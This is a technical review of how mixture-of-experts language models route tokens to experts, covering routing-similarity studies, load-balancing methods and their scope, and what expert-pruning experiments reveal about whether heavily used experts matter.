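If routing followed the meaning of a problem, solutions to the same problem should use similar experts regardless of which model wrote them. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested this with solutions by 60 models to 30 questions from HMMT, a high-school maths competition. Expert numbers don't correspond between models, so solutions have to be compared within the same mixture-of-experts model, and they did this with three such models. For each solution and layer, they took the smallest set of experts that together received 80% of the selections, and compared these sets by Jaccard similarity.

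Routing similarity was about 60% both for solutions to the same question by different models and for solutions to different questions by the same model. It was much higher for two solutions to the same question by the same model. So the question and the model that wrote the solution both affect routing, by similar amounts. The model's habits of phrasing, notation and layout could easily explain its effect, since they change a large share of the tokens.

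The 60% similarity is hard to interpret without a chance baseline. If all experts were used equally, it would take 80% of them to cover 80% of the selections, and two random sets of that size would have a similarity of 67%. Real use is less even, which lowers the chance level by an unknown amount. The comparison between conditions doesn't depend on this baseline in the same way, and it shows that similar expert use alone can't identify a maths problem from its solutions.

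Another test compared expert use in the prompt and generation phases of Ling-mini, an instruction-tuned model. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that asked for different concepts in the same style, for the same concept in plain or mathematical language, or for solutions to competition problems in different languages. Within each pair, expert use was nearly identical while the model read the prompts. During generation, the similarity stayed high for some pairs and dropped sharply for others, and the prompt-phase figures did not predict which pairs would diverge.

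Paired prompts like these probably share most of their words, so we should expect near-identical counts. A phrase such as "in French" adds two tokens to the prompt but changes almost every token of the answer. The model must have processed the instruction to follow it, but averaging the count over the whole prompt hides the instruction's effect. Finding out which experts the model uses to write French answers requires counting while it writes them.

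In its later layers, gpt-oss-20b used almost the same experts for both a question from *Humanity's Last Exam* (a very hard test across many subjects) and a passage on the history of Wimbledon. As the model wrote its answer to the exam question, its expert use diverged from that of the Wimbledon passage.

To see whether the unused experts mattered, they counted expert use on one handwritten paragraph, kept the 12 most-used of the 32 experts in the last layers, and removed the other 20. Doing this in the last two layers raised the loss by less than 10% on prompts about four topics. When the text also included answers, the loss rose substantially, whether gpt-oss-20b or another model had written them.

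The increase on prompts is small, but if the loss was 3 nats before, for example, a 10% rise would still cut the probability of the right token by about a quarter. The contrast with the answers matters more, because anyone who chose which experts to delete by counting how often the router picked them on prompts would have deleted some that the model needs for writing.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that the fixed format of gpt-oss-20b's answers is the cause. Every answer starts with the same markers and often a stock phrase such as "We need to", so late hidden states may represent the coming output more than the text being read. In support of this, the overlap shrank when they removed the chat formatting, and ERNIE-4.5, a model without reasoning training, showed no comparable collapse. But they produced something similar in other models by repeating the input up to 12 times, so a fixed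 answer format can't be the only cause.

### Did the router choose well?

Geometry can explain why the router selected an expert, but not whether another expert would have done better. In the forced-selection experiment by Yoon and colleagues on Qwen3-30B-A3B, another set of experts usually did better than the router's set on the few tokens where the choice mattered most. They call these tokens "fragile", meaning that the model gave the actual next token a probability of 50% or less on average across the sampled alternative sets.

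They found the same pattern in three other models, again in the final layer and on correct solutions to hard maths problems:

| Model | Fragile tokens | Probability with router's set | Probability with best set | Router's set ranked first | Router's set in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.9% | 40% | 61% | 0.8% | 37% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.8% | 26% | 38% | 1.8% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 11.9% | 43% | 68% | 0.6% | 26% |
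| OLMoE | 14.8% | 57% | 78% | 6.4% | 59% |

All columns after the first number cover only fragile tokens. Chance levels for the last two columns are 3% and 30%. Yoon and colleagues call the routers uninformative on fragile tokens, which is fair for DeepSeek-V2-Lite but too harsh for OLMoE, whose router did about twice as well as chance on both measures. The gap between the router's expert set and the best one was also smaller in earlier layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, at 11 points in the first layer and 13 in the middle, compared with 20 in the last. The last-layer gap was also about 20 points on competition maths and graduate-level science questions.

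A low rate of first places doesn't by itself prove bad routing. The router's set contains the highest-scoring experts, and the sampled sets vary randomly from it. A sampled set can do better or worse than the router's, so the first and last ranks tend to go to sampled sets and the router's set usually falls in between.

A more basic problem is that the study counts a set of experts as better if it gives more probability to the token that appeared in the solution. Where a solution could continue equally well with "so" or "thus", 50% for each is a good prediction. A set that gives 70% to "so" looks better only because the solution happened to use "so". Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overstate the room for improvement when the actual token was a matter of luck. The overstatement is probably largest on fragile tokens, where several continuations are often reasonable.

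In a more practical check, Yoon and colleagues tested whether better routing leads to more correct answers. They retrained only the final router of Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b, less than 0.001% of the parameters, on about 2,200 correct maths solutions for each. For each token with a loss above 0.1 nats, they sampled other sets of experts and picked the one with the lowest loss. If its loss was lower than the current set's, training raised the scores of experts found only in the better set and lowered the scores of experts found only in the current one. The retrained models then made 160 attempts at each of 90 competition problems.

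The chance of at least one correct answer in K attempts rose slightly for most values of K, but the rise exceeded sampling error for only some of them. Yoon and colleagues present this as proof that some improvement is possible, not as a useful training method. Even that claim needs some care, because they compared the retrained router only with the original, not with one trained on the same solutions in the ordinary way. On fragile tokens in an unchanged set of solutions, the new router's choice of experts came first more often (1.9%, against 0.6% for the original), but the average probability of the actual token fell from 37.5% to 35%.

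Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *Routing Manifold Alignment Improves Generalization of Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, report larger gains. They searched for the routing weights that would minimise the loss on the correct answer to each exam question. With these weights, DeepSeekMoE's average accuracy on eight tests rose from 66.6% to 80%. Because the search used the correct answers, this is an upper limit that no real router could be expected to reach. They then trained routers to give each question routing weights close to those of similar questions that the model had answered correctly. This raised DeepSeekMoE's accuracy on MMLU from 46.2% to 56.8%, compared with 49.3% for ordinary router training. This is better evidence that existing routers leave some of the experts' ability unused, at least on exam questions.

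### Why training never scores the experts left out

It would be odd if trained routers always found the best experts, because ordinary training never tells them how the others would have done. Let $s_j$ be the router's score for expert j, C the loss and y the layer's weighted sum of expert outputs. Under the rule that Mixtral and gpt-oss-20b use for routing weights, the gradient (the rate at which the loss changes with the score) is

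$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_j} = g_j(x)\; \nabla_y C \cdot \bigl(E_j(x) - y\bigr)$$

for a selected expert, and zero for every other. The bracket is the difference between this expert's output and the mixture. If moving the mixture towards that output would lower the loss, training raises the score. For an expert that did not run, there is no $E_j(x)$ to compare. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, that applies to 120 of the 128 experts on each token.

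Under OLMoE's rule, the unselected experts' scores still get a gradient because they are in the denominator of the softmax. But that gradient depends only on the outputs of the experts that ran, so it doesn't reflect what the others could have contributed. Load-balancing methods can bring neglected experts into use, but they are based on how many tokens each expert receives, not how well it would have handled a particular token.

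The same arithmetic gives a reason to expect some match between selection and ability. An expert learns only from tokens that the router sends to it, so it should get better at those. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, point out that the two sides even learn in the same direction. After processing a token with input x, plain gradient descent changes a selected expert's row in the router by a multiple of x. It also changes the weights through which that expert's neurons read their input by multiples of the same x. Over time, both come to reflect the same history of tokens. (The optimisers used in practice rescale the updates, so the match is only approximate.)

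Their measurements partly support this. Higher router scores went with stronger activity inside the selected experts in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, measured on the last tokens of 1,000 Wikipedia titles. Each neuron in these models receives its input through two sets of weights, called gate and up. Selected experts responded more strongly than unselected ones through both sets in OLMoE, but on average only through the gate weights in Qwen3 and almost only through the up weights in DeepSeek, and a strong response isn't necessarily helpful.

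Ahrac and colleagues also ran an intervention in OLMoE. They removed the component along each selected expert's router row from that expert's input, leaving the choice of experts and the routing weights unchanged. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing a typical control direction taken from the expert's own weights. So the experts use the information that got them selected, or at least something that lies in the same direction. The comparison did not equalise how much of the input each removal took away, which could explain part of the difference.

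If a router mostly learns which tokens an expert has received before, routing by a running average of those tokens should work nearly as well. Ahrac and colleagues trained a model of about a billion parameters whose router has no learned weights. The router keeps a running average of the hidden states each expert has received and sends new tokens to the experts with the most similar averages, after a small correction for load. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, was only 2.6% higher than with a learned router. The extra loss was largest on rare tokens, which an average represents badly.

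Other simple routers also do surprisingly well. Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli (2026), in *Self-Routing*, took the expert scores directly from some of the hidden state's entries and got results close to those of a learned router. Such a model can still learn to route by learning what to put in those entries. Ternovtsii (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, assigned tokens by a hash or by a fixed random rule. In models of about 80 million parameters, these rules and a version with only one expert per token raised perplexity by 1.1 to 2.2 points, from about 34.

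A fixed rule like this ignores what each expert does well, but each expert can adapt to the tokens it receives. An expert's counts could then be heavily concentrated on certain words, and removing the expert might well damage the model's handling of them. It would be good at those words because the rule assigned them to it, and a different rule would have made another expert good at them instead. Random routing did much worse in the *Self-Routing* experiments, possibly because the assignments kept changing and the experts had nothing stable to adapt to. Both results come from small models, so crude routing could hurt performance more at scale.

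### Tying selection to ability

Lv, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss*, tried to build the missing connection between router and experts into training. Running every expert on every token would lose the computational savings of the design, so they use each expert's router row as a stand-in for the tokens that the expert receives. They add a little random noise to the row and feed it to all the experts in the layer. With 64 experts, this takes 4,096 small computations per layer, however many tokens are in the batch.

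Let $M_{ij}$ be the strength of expert j's internal response to the stand-in for expert i. The added loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \ne i} \Bigl[ \max(M_{ij} - \alpha M_{ii},\, 0) + \max(M_{ji} - \alpha M_{ii},\, 0) \Bigr].$$

The first term penalises the model when another expert responds too strongly to expert i's stand-in, and the second when expert i responds too strongly to another expert's stand-in. With α = 1, each expert only has to respond more strongly to its own stand-in than to any other, and more strongly to it than any other expert does. Smaller values of α require a wider margin.

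In models with 15 billion parameters and 256 experts per layer, the added loss improved scores on all eight reported tests, by 0.4 to 2.2 points. MMLU accuracy, for example, rose from 63.2% to 64.6%. The loss slowed training by less than 1% and added no overhead when running the finished model. Forcing experts further apart did not always help. In smaller models with 64 experts, α = 1 worked best and stricter settings did worse, while the larger models did best at α = 0.5.

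Lv and colleagues also applied their measure to an ordinary model trained without the added loss. In every layer, some expert responded more strongly to another's stand-in than the rules with α = 1 allow, and in the last layer the response exceeded the limit more than fourfold. They conclude that routers and experts are only weakly coupled, which seems to contradict Ahrac and colleagues.

The two findings can both be true, because Ahrac and colleagues compared each expert's responses with that expert's own average, while Lv and colleagues compared raw strengths between experts. Suppose expert A's responses range from 10 to 12 and expert B's from 2 to 4. Each may respond most strongly to the tokens the router sends it, but A would still respond more strongly than B to B's tokens. Lv and colleagues would count this as a mismatch. Neither comparison shows whether A would also do better on those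 tokens, since both groups measured the strength of a response and not its effect on the prediction.

So when the router sends most chemical formulas to expert 12, we can reasonably infer that expert 12 was trained on more hidden states like theirs than most other experts were, and it may well handle them better as a result. But the count can't show that it handles them better than the experts the router didn't choose, because those experts weren't compared during training. A preference measured on prompts also doesn't show which experts the model will use when it generates text about chemistry.

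## How does load balancing change what the counts mean?

Developers train nearly all large mixture-of-experts models with load balancing, which pushes the router to use every expert about equally often. Some versions balance use within a few pages of text at a time. The counts that researchers later collect therefore reflect both the balancing rule and how the router would divide tokens without it.

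### Why routers collapse

At the start of training the router's matrix is random, so some experts score a little higher than others on most tokens. They receive more tokens and improve faster. Training on the prediction loss then raises their scores further, because only the experts that ran contribute to the prediction. Unchecked, this loop can leave a few experts handling most of the tokens while the rest barely learn, which researchers call routing collapse. Uneven use also wastes hardware, because large models spread their experts over many chips and the other chips have to wait for the busiest one.

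*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* already included a penalty that grows with the variance of the experts' loads. Its models also started training with nearly equal loads, so that no device would run out of memory before the penalty took effect.

Many later models use a different penalty, the auxiliary loss. For a layer with N experts it is

$$L_{\text{bal}} = N \sum_{i} f_i P_i,$$

where $f_i$ is expert i's share of the selections in a batch and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives it. Training adds this number, multiplied by a small weight, to the prediction loss. With four experts and an even split, it is 4 × (4 × 0.25²) = 1. If one expert has 70% of both the selections and the probability and the others have 10% each, it is 4 × (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 2.08. If one expert has everything, it is 4.

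The formula includes probabilities because counts alone can't train a router: a tiny change in a score usually leaves the selection as it was. For a token to which the router gives probabilities $p_i$, in a batch of T tokens, the gradient for expert j's score is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{bal}}}{\partial s_j} = \frac{N}{T}\, p_j \Bigl( f_j - \sum_i f_i\, p_i \Bigr).$$

Training lowers the score if expert j is busier than the average expert, with the average weighted by this token's probabilities.

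A low load-balancing loss doesn't guarantee that the experts are used evenly. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that when the experts' average probabilities are equal, the loss is the same however the tokens are distributed. Suppose a router with two experts and k = 1 assigns probabilities of 52% to expert A and 48% to expert B on nine tokens out of ten, and 32% to A and 68% to B on the tenth. Both average probabilities are 50%, so the loss is 1, even though A receives 90% of the tokens.

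The weight on the load-balancing loss is hard to set. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried values from 0 to 0.01 in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*. Small weights led to routing collapse, while large ones limited load imbalance but made the model's predictions noticeably worse.

### Adjusting a bias instead

Wang, Gao and colleagues proposed correcting the selection directly by giving each expert a bias, which starts at zero. The router selects the k experts with the highest sum of score and bias, but the routing weights depend only on the scores. After each training batch, the method lowers the bias by 0.001 for every expert that received more tokens than average and raises it by 0.001 for every expert that received fewer.

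In a model with a billion parameters and 64 routed experts per layer, the busiest expert in each layer received on average 72% more than an equal share of tokens under the auxiliary loss and 4% more under the bias method. Perplexity was also slightly lower with the bias method, at 9.50 compared with 9.56. A model three times as large gave similar results. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the same method in a much larger model, combined with a very weak auxiliary loss within each sequence. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026) reports that most recent open models have adopted the bias method, though Qwen3.8-Flash-Next still relies on the auxiliary loss.

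When load balancing adds a bias to each expert's score, an expert's count can differ sharply from what the router's scores alone would produce. If the router scores expert A 0.1 higher than expert B on every token, the two get equal loads only once A's bias is about 0.1 lower than B's, and the counts then no longer reflect the difference in scores. Hernanz cites an audit of released models which found that, in some layers of Kimi K2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5, the biases kept the highest-scoring expert from being selected for most tokens. This almost never happened in DeepSeek-V3. Recording the scores before the bias is added, as well as the selections, would show which experts the router favors in such models.

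### Balance over how much text?

Both methods measure balance over a group of tokens. The size of that group, often called the balancing scope, determines whether balancing discourages experts from specialising.

In a layer with two experts and k = 1, trained on half maths and half law, the router might send all the maths to expert A and all the law to expert B, with near certainty each time. Over a batch with equal amounts of both subjects, each expert gets half the selections and half the probability, so the auxiliary loss is 2 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 1, as low as for any even split. Over a batch of maths alone, A gets all the selections and nearly all the probability, so the loss is almost 2 × (1 + 0) = 2, the worst possible value. A router that sent half of each subject to each expert would score 1 on both batches. So if training computes the loss on single-subject batches, it penalises the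 division of labour that researchers later look for.

This is a common situation. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, found that most open training frameworks computed the loss separately on each device's small "micro-batch", which may hold only a few sequences, often from one domain. They instead combined the selection counts from many devices before computing the loss, and trained otherwise identical models both ways:

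| Total parameters | Training tokens | Sequences balanced together | Perplexity | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | 4 → 512 | 8.17 → 8.04 | 41.6% → 43.5% |
| 3.4 billion | 400 billion | 4 → 512 | 7.35 → 7.20 | 49.0% → 49.8% |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | 16 → 512 | 5.78 → 5.60 | 60.0% → 60.8% |
| 43 billion | 120 billion | 8 → 128 | 5.86 → 5.78 | 55.0% → 57.3% |

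With micro-batch balancing, most experts were selected about equally often on English literature, and none had a selection frequency above 15%, even on code or maths. With balancing over the global batch (all the sequences in one training step), many experts exceeded 20% on maths. Three kinds of Chinese text shared many of their most often selected experts, and these hardly overlapped with the experts selected most often for code.

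The improvement came from the more varied text in a larger group, not from the less noisy estimate of each expert's load that a larger group also gives. Qiu and colleagues tested this by computing the load-balancing loss on only as many tokens as a micro-batch holds, drawn at random from the global batch. Perplexity was 8.041, against 8.038 for the full global batch and 8.167 for ordinary micro-batches. Reducing the micro-batch loss to a half or an eighth of its usual weight still left perplexity at 8.15 and 8.16.

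The bias method is just as sensitive to how many sequences the counts cover. Perplexity was 8.52 with counts from four sequences and 8.08 with counts from 512. This weakens the original case for preferring the bias to the loss, because Wang, Gao and colleagues updated the bias from whole batches but defined the loss on single sequences.

The timing of a balancing rule also matters. When Qiu and colleagues switched from balancing over 2 sequences to balancing over 512 after a tenth of the training, the final perplexity was 7.28, compared with 7.20 for a model that used 512 throughout and 7.38 for one that stayed at 2. Routers seem to settle early, so a finished model may still show the effects of a balancing rule that its developers dropped long before training ended.

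These results are strong evidence that the balancing scope changes routing specialisation. Whether it changes functional specialisation is less clear, because Qiu and colleagues judged specialisation mainly by selection frequency, as they acknowledge, and otherwise by the router's scores. The better perplexity shows that the whole model improved, but not that maths came to depend on the experts often selected for it.

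### A test with known domains

Nobody knows what ideal routing would look like on ordinary training text. In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) built a case where a good routing is known. They trained small models on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in eight languages with mostly distinct scripts, such as Thai, Hebrew and Korean. The models had one layer with 32 experts and selected four per token, so each language could have four experts to itself.

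For comparison, they built a reference router that assigns tokens by language. They first trained a classifier to guess the language from a single token, because digits, punctuation and many names occur in every language. When the classifier was confident, the router sent the token to that language's four experts. It left the remaining tokens to learned routing. The reference router did best when it assigned about half the tokens by language, with a lower loss than any of the fully learned routers they tested. Assigning every token by language gave the worst results of all, so complete domain specialisation was a bad target even with domains this distinct.

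Their measure of specialisation, routing purity, is the share of an expert's language-specific tokens that comes from that expert's most common language, averaged over the experts. An expert that serves one language scores 1, and one that draws equally on all eight scores 0.125. They also measured how evenly the router used the experts by capping each expert's share of the load at 1/N and adding up the results. The 70/10/10/10 split from earlier would score 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.55, and an even split would score 1.

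Across 98 configurations, when load was balanced within single sequences, the more evenly a model used its experts, the less pure they were. Balancing over more sequences allowed both more even use and purer experts. The choice of balancing method, whether a loss, a bias or one of two algorithms that assign tokens more directly, made little difference once balancing covered enough sequences.

Some training systems also cap how many tokens an expert may accept and skip the expert computation for the rest. Under strict caps, balancing over a large scope lost its advantage, and strong balancing over small groups gave the lowest loss. A model's domain profile can therefore depend on a memory limit unrelated to language.

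Falke and colleagues then trained models with 9.6 billion parameters, 35 times as many as before, on two trillion tokens of ordinary text. They balanced over 4, 16 or 64 sequences. All the models used their experts about equally evenly (a score of roughly 0.96), but those balanced over more sequences predicted held-out text better, especially specialised text such as arXiv papers and maths. This fits the idea that a larger scope allows useful specialisation. However, they reported loss but not purity for these models, because measuring purity requires known domains, so the specialisation is an inference.

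Another reason to be cautious about generalizing from languages to ordinary subjects comes from Falke and colleagues, who also trained their 98 small configurations on a normal training mix. A combined score for purity and even use had a rank correlation of −0.80 with the loss on the language data, but only −0.28 on the normal mix. The researchers conclude that validation loss is too noisy at small scale to reveal good routing. The weaker correlation could equally mean that neat separation by domain matters less when the domains overlap.

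### What all tokens have in common

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick give a geometric account of what the loss does to a router. Their Proposition 1 concerns the differences between hidden states and Proposition 2 what they share. Each token's hidden state is $x_t = \mu + \xi_t$, where $\mu$ is the same for all tokens and the individual parts $\xi_t$ average to zero. If $r_i$ is expert $i$'s row in the router, $\mu$ adds $r_i \cdot \mu$ to that expert's score on every token.

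The proof uses a simplified loss, the squared distance between the experts' average probabilities and an equal split. When scores are small, the softmax is nearly linear, and the individual parts cancel in the average:

$$P_i \approx \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{N}\Bigl( r_i \cdot \mu - \frac{1}{N}\sum_j r_j \cdot \mu \Bigr).$$

The average probabilities are equal only if the shared direction μ adds the same amount to every expert's score. This doesn't change which experts score highest, so μ has no effect on routing when the router is perfectly balanced.

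Suppose μ adds 3 to expert A's score and 1 to expert B's, while the individual parts move each score by at most 0.5. A then always scores higher. If μ instead adds 2 to both, the individual parts determine which expert scores higher. By evening out μ's contributions, the load-balancing loss can make routing more sensitive to differences between tokens.

The same argument may explain why small batches are harmful. In a batch of pure maths, the shared part includes whatever marks the tokens as maths, so the loss pushes the router to ignore that too. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest a similar explanation for the results of Qiu and colleagues, but did not train models to test it.

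The proposition assumes small scores and a router trained only for balance, so real routers should follow it only in part. In gpt-oss-20b, which Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick list as trained with an auxiliary loss, hidden states became more alike in deeper layers, but the router's outputs stopped becoming more alike after layer 11 because the router responded less to the direction the hidden states shared. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, also trained with the loss, showed similar suppression, while Moonlight and Trinity Mini, which balance load with biases instead, did not.

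This contrast is weaker than it looks because the models also differed in their optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The two trained with the loss used AdamW, a standard optimiser, and the other two used a newer one, Muon. In Trinity Mini, hidden states also did not grow more alike with depth, so there was less to suppress.

Hernanz's experiments help to separate the two factors, though in models that use only 55 million parameters per token. With Muon on everything except the router, the embeddings and the output layer, the inputs to the first router had an average cosine similarity of about 0.4, against 0.07 with AdamW (1 would mean identical directions). So the optimiser affects how much hidden states share. But as Proposition 2 predicts, using an auxiliary loss as well as the bias, with the optimiser unchanged, narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest average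 expert scores in that layer, under all three combinations of optimisers and in every repeat. If a model uses only biases for balancing, the router can keep its shared preference, because the biases cancel it outside the router.

### Even use and flat profiles

Equal counts in a load-balanced layer show that the balancing worked. If every expert has a utilisation rate of k/N, differences in their average effect come entirely from their effect per use, which the counts don't measure. Any small differences in use that remain may reflect the balancing rule as much as the experts' value.

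Another of Hernanz's experiments shows that expert use can change greatly with little effect on performance. Early in training with Muon, the busiest expert in the first mixture-of-experts layer received 3.3 to 4.7 times its fair share. Subtracting the average hidden state from that router's inputs cut this to between 1.1 and 1.2 times, but changed the loss after 3,000 steps by about 0.001 nats at most. The model was small and at an early stage of training, so the result may not hold for larger models or longer training.

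A flat domain profile can arise because routing by domain did not help the model, or because the balancing rule penalised it. Qiu and colleagues suggest that micro-batch balancing partly explains the flat profiles of Mixtral and OpenMoE. They did not retrain either model, so for Mixtral this is only one possible explanation, along with upcycling and its small number of large experts. If the balancing scope is unknown, a flat profile shows that the router spreads each domain across many experts, but not that mixtures of experts have no tendency to specialise by domain.

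Clear preferences are easier to interpret, because small-scope balancing works against them. They still show only where tokens go.

### Does balancing suppress a core of general experts?

The standing-committee study proposed a different interpretation of uneven routing, in which models naturally develop a core of general experts and losses that enforce uniform use may work against this. If so, balancing would hide a real feature of how these models tend to compute.

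Some evidence supports this. A load-balancing loss that is too strong harms performance, and in the language experiment about half the tokens were better left without a fixed domain. Generic tokens are common, and a few experts could reasonably handle many of them.

But the feedback loop that causes collapse would reinforce almost any early lead, even one that arose by chance, so a router's tendency to concentrate isn't evidence that concentration is useful. If models needed a heavily used core of experts, evening out the loads should have hurt them. Wang, Gao and colleagues instead found slightly better perplexity alongside much more even loads. Their models had two shared experts that could have served as a general core, so the result doesn't show what would happen without them.

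A committee can also exist in a perfectly balanced model. Balancing over a large batch constrains only each expert's total, so the router could send the last token of every exam question to the same few experts and send them fewer tokens of other kinds. This may be what the standing-committee study found. The evidence supports the claim that balancing does harm when it is too strong or covers too little text, but it doesn't establish that balancing suppresses a natural core.

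### Failures that load figures miss

Engineers watch load figures during training to catch collapse, but good figures can hide other problems. For example, averaging over layers can hide a severe imbalance in one layer. According to Hernanz, the busiest expert in the first mixture-of-experts layer of Nemotron 3 Ultra received 4.8 times its fair share early in training and about 12 times later, while the figure in the median layer stayed near 1.2.

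In a blog post on models with about 50 billion parameters and 512 experts per layer, Li, Jin and colleagues describe a failure in which experts don't become meaningfully different from one another, even though token counts can be perfectly balanced. They recommend looking at the gap between the highest and lowest scores among the selected experts. If it is tiny, the router barely distinguishes even among the experts it picked, and others just below the cut-off might have done as well. They found early layers more prone to this problem, and later layers more prone to domination by a few experts.

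They also propose measuring imbalance by each expert's share of the total routing weight instead of its share of tokens. Suppose a router picks two of four experts for each token, and picks each expert equally often. If expert A gets 80% of the weight whenever it is picked, it ends up with 40% of the total, and the others average 20% each. The token counts are perfectly balanced, but A has 60% more than an equal share of the weight. Measuring by weight is an improvement, though a large routing weight still doesn't necessarily mean a large effect.

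Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 60 and 180 billion parameters and 768 experts per layer, eight of them active per token. Training loss, validation loss and load balance all looked healthy, but the experts' weights in the lower layers were shrinking towards zero, and switching off all the routed experts in those layers barely changed the model's quality. If the experts were used evenly, each would have processed about 1% of tokens, the same as an expert in a layer that did affect quality. According to Hernanz's summary of the 60-billion-parameter experiments, the weights no longer collapsed with the Muon optimiser, but switching off the experts still made little difference.

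## Are heavily used experts the ones that matter?

In the lower layers of those models, every expert handled its share of the tokens, yet the model hardly needed any of those experts. Engineers who compress mixtures of experts often assume that an expert's importance matches its use, so experts with little traffic can be removed with little harm. Their work is a good test of this assumption because they delete the experts that some statistic ranks lowest, then measure what the model can still do.

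Engineers delete experts to save memory. Each token uses only a few experts, but the next token may use others, so the hardware has to hold all of them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, report that Qwen3-30B-A3B takes 57 gigabytes to load, and 30 after they delete half its experts. In one-shot pruning, the simplest procedure, an engineer runs the model once on sample text (the calibration text), scores every expert, and deletes the lowest scorers in each layer along with their rows in the router, without retraining the model afterwards.

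### Scoring an expert

Most scores combine up to three quantities: how often the router selects expert $i$, the routing weight $g_i(x)$, and the length of the expert's output, $\lVert E_i(x) \rVert$.

| Score | What it computes over the tokens that select expert i |
|---|---|
| Frequency | number of tokens |
| Weighted frequency | sum of $g_i(x)$ |
| Summed activation norm | sum of $\lVert E_i(x) \rVert$ |
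| REAP | average of $g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x) \rVert$ |
| Mean activation norm | average of $\lVert E_i(x) \rVert$ |

The summed activation norm still favors heavily used experts, because it grows every time the router selects the expert. In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) avoid this by using an average, to protect specialists that the router seldom selects but that add a lot when it does.

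All five scores come from the unmodified model, so they are observational evidence, REAP included. The deletion that follows is the intervention.

### What happened after the deletions

In *Finding Fantastic Experts in MoEs*, Jaiswal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 16 criteria for choosing which experts to delete from Mixtral. They deleted one expert per layer, fine-tuned the model briefly, rescored the remaining experts and repeated. Deleting the experts with the lowest summed activation norm worked best. With half the experts gone, perplexity on web text rose from 7.82 to 9.99, compared with 13.71 for random deletions. Deleting the least frequently used experts did worse than using the activation norm, but another criterion based on routing came close, at 10.43. It finds the two experts in a layer that share the most tokens and deletes the less used one.

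Random deletion is a noisy baseline, though. The paper reports one-shot and step-by-step pruning separately, but the two are identical at the first step, so it lists two results for removing one random expert per layer without fine-tuning. For the version of Mixtral without instruction tuning, the perplexities are 11.25 and 7.94, and the lower one matches the 7.95 from one-shot deletion by activation norm. The worse run presumably removed one of the few experts whose loss cripples the model. A good criterion may therefore help in Mixtral partly by avoiding those experts.

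Lasby and colleagues tested much larger models, with calibration text chosen to suit the task and no fine-tuning. Their average scores on two sets of coding problems were:

| Model | Experts deleted | Unpruned | Frequency | Summed activation norm | REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25% | 55.8% | 55.3% | 55.4% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50% | 55.8% | 45.2% | 53.0% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 25% | 63.6% | 51.6% | 62.3% | 62.4% |
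| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 50% | 63.6% | 1.0% | 58.0% | 61.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 25% | 63.1% | 28.4% | 57.9% | 64.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 50% | 63.1% | 5.6% | 48.7% | 62.4% |

Deleting the less used half of Qwen3-Coder-480B's experts destroyed its ability to program, while deleting the half with the lowest REAP scores lowered its performance by less than two points. In this model, the choice of experts mattered, and low usage did not identify the ones it could do without. Qwen3-30B-A3B did equally well under all three criteria when a quarter of its experts were removed. That result alone would be consistent either with frequency identifying dispensable experts or with the choice making no difference.

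Frequency also depends heavily on the text that the engineer counts on. Liu and colleagues deleted a quarter of the experts in four models, once with scores from a general web crawl and once with scores from programming exercises, then gave the models coding problems:

| Model | Unpruned | Frequency on web text | Mean activation norm on web text | Frequency on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 34% | 0% | 1% | 34% |
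| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 55% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 87% | 25% | 34% | 82% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 87% | 0% | 87% | 86% |

Qwen3-30B-A3B lost all its coding ability when experts were deleted using router selection counts from web text, but almost none when the counts came from code. Its score on grade-school maths problems fell only from 92% to 90% with the web counts, so the deletions had not broken the model in general. Some experts probably matter mainly for code and are rarely selected on web text. Using the mean activation norm instead kept these experts in Qwen3, since it ignores how often the router selects an expert, but it helped little in OLMoE or DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

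Jaiswal and colleagues, by contrast, found that how often Mixtral used each expert did not depend strongly on the calibration text. This is consistent with Mixtral's routing, which varies little between domains. In a model whose routing varies more, a ranking of experts by use applies only to the kind of text it was measured on.

*Ban&Pick* (2025) provides evidence that heavily used experts matter by adding them instead of deleting them. The researchers took the three most selected experts in each of 26 layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, forced each expert in turn into the computation on top of the router's own choices, and measured accuracy on Winogrande, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns. The best addition raised accuracy by 1.81%. But the search covered 78 candidates, and the best of 78 will tend to look helpful by luck. The search also left out rarely selected experts, so it gives no reason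 to think that they would have helped less.

### Disabling each token's favourite experts

An older test is easy to mistake for direct evidence about heavily used experts. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) tested whether the experts in an early DeepSeek model were redundant. The model had two billion parameters, with one shared expert and 63 routed experts per layer, seven of them active per token. For each token, the developers masked some of the experts with the highest routing probability and let the router choose seven from the rest. The loss rose faster than in a comparison model with 16 larger experts per layer, although both models started with the same loss. The developers concluded that their experts were harder to replace.

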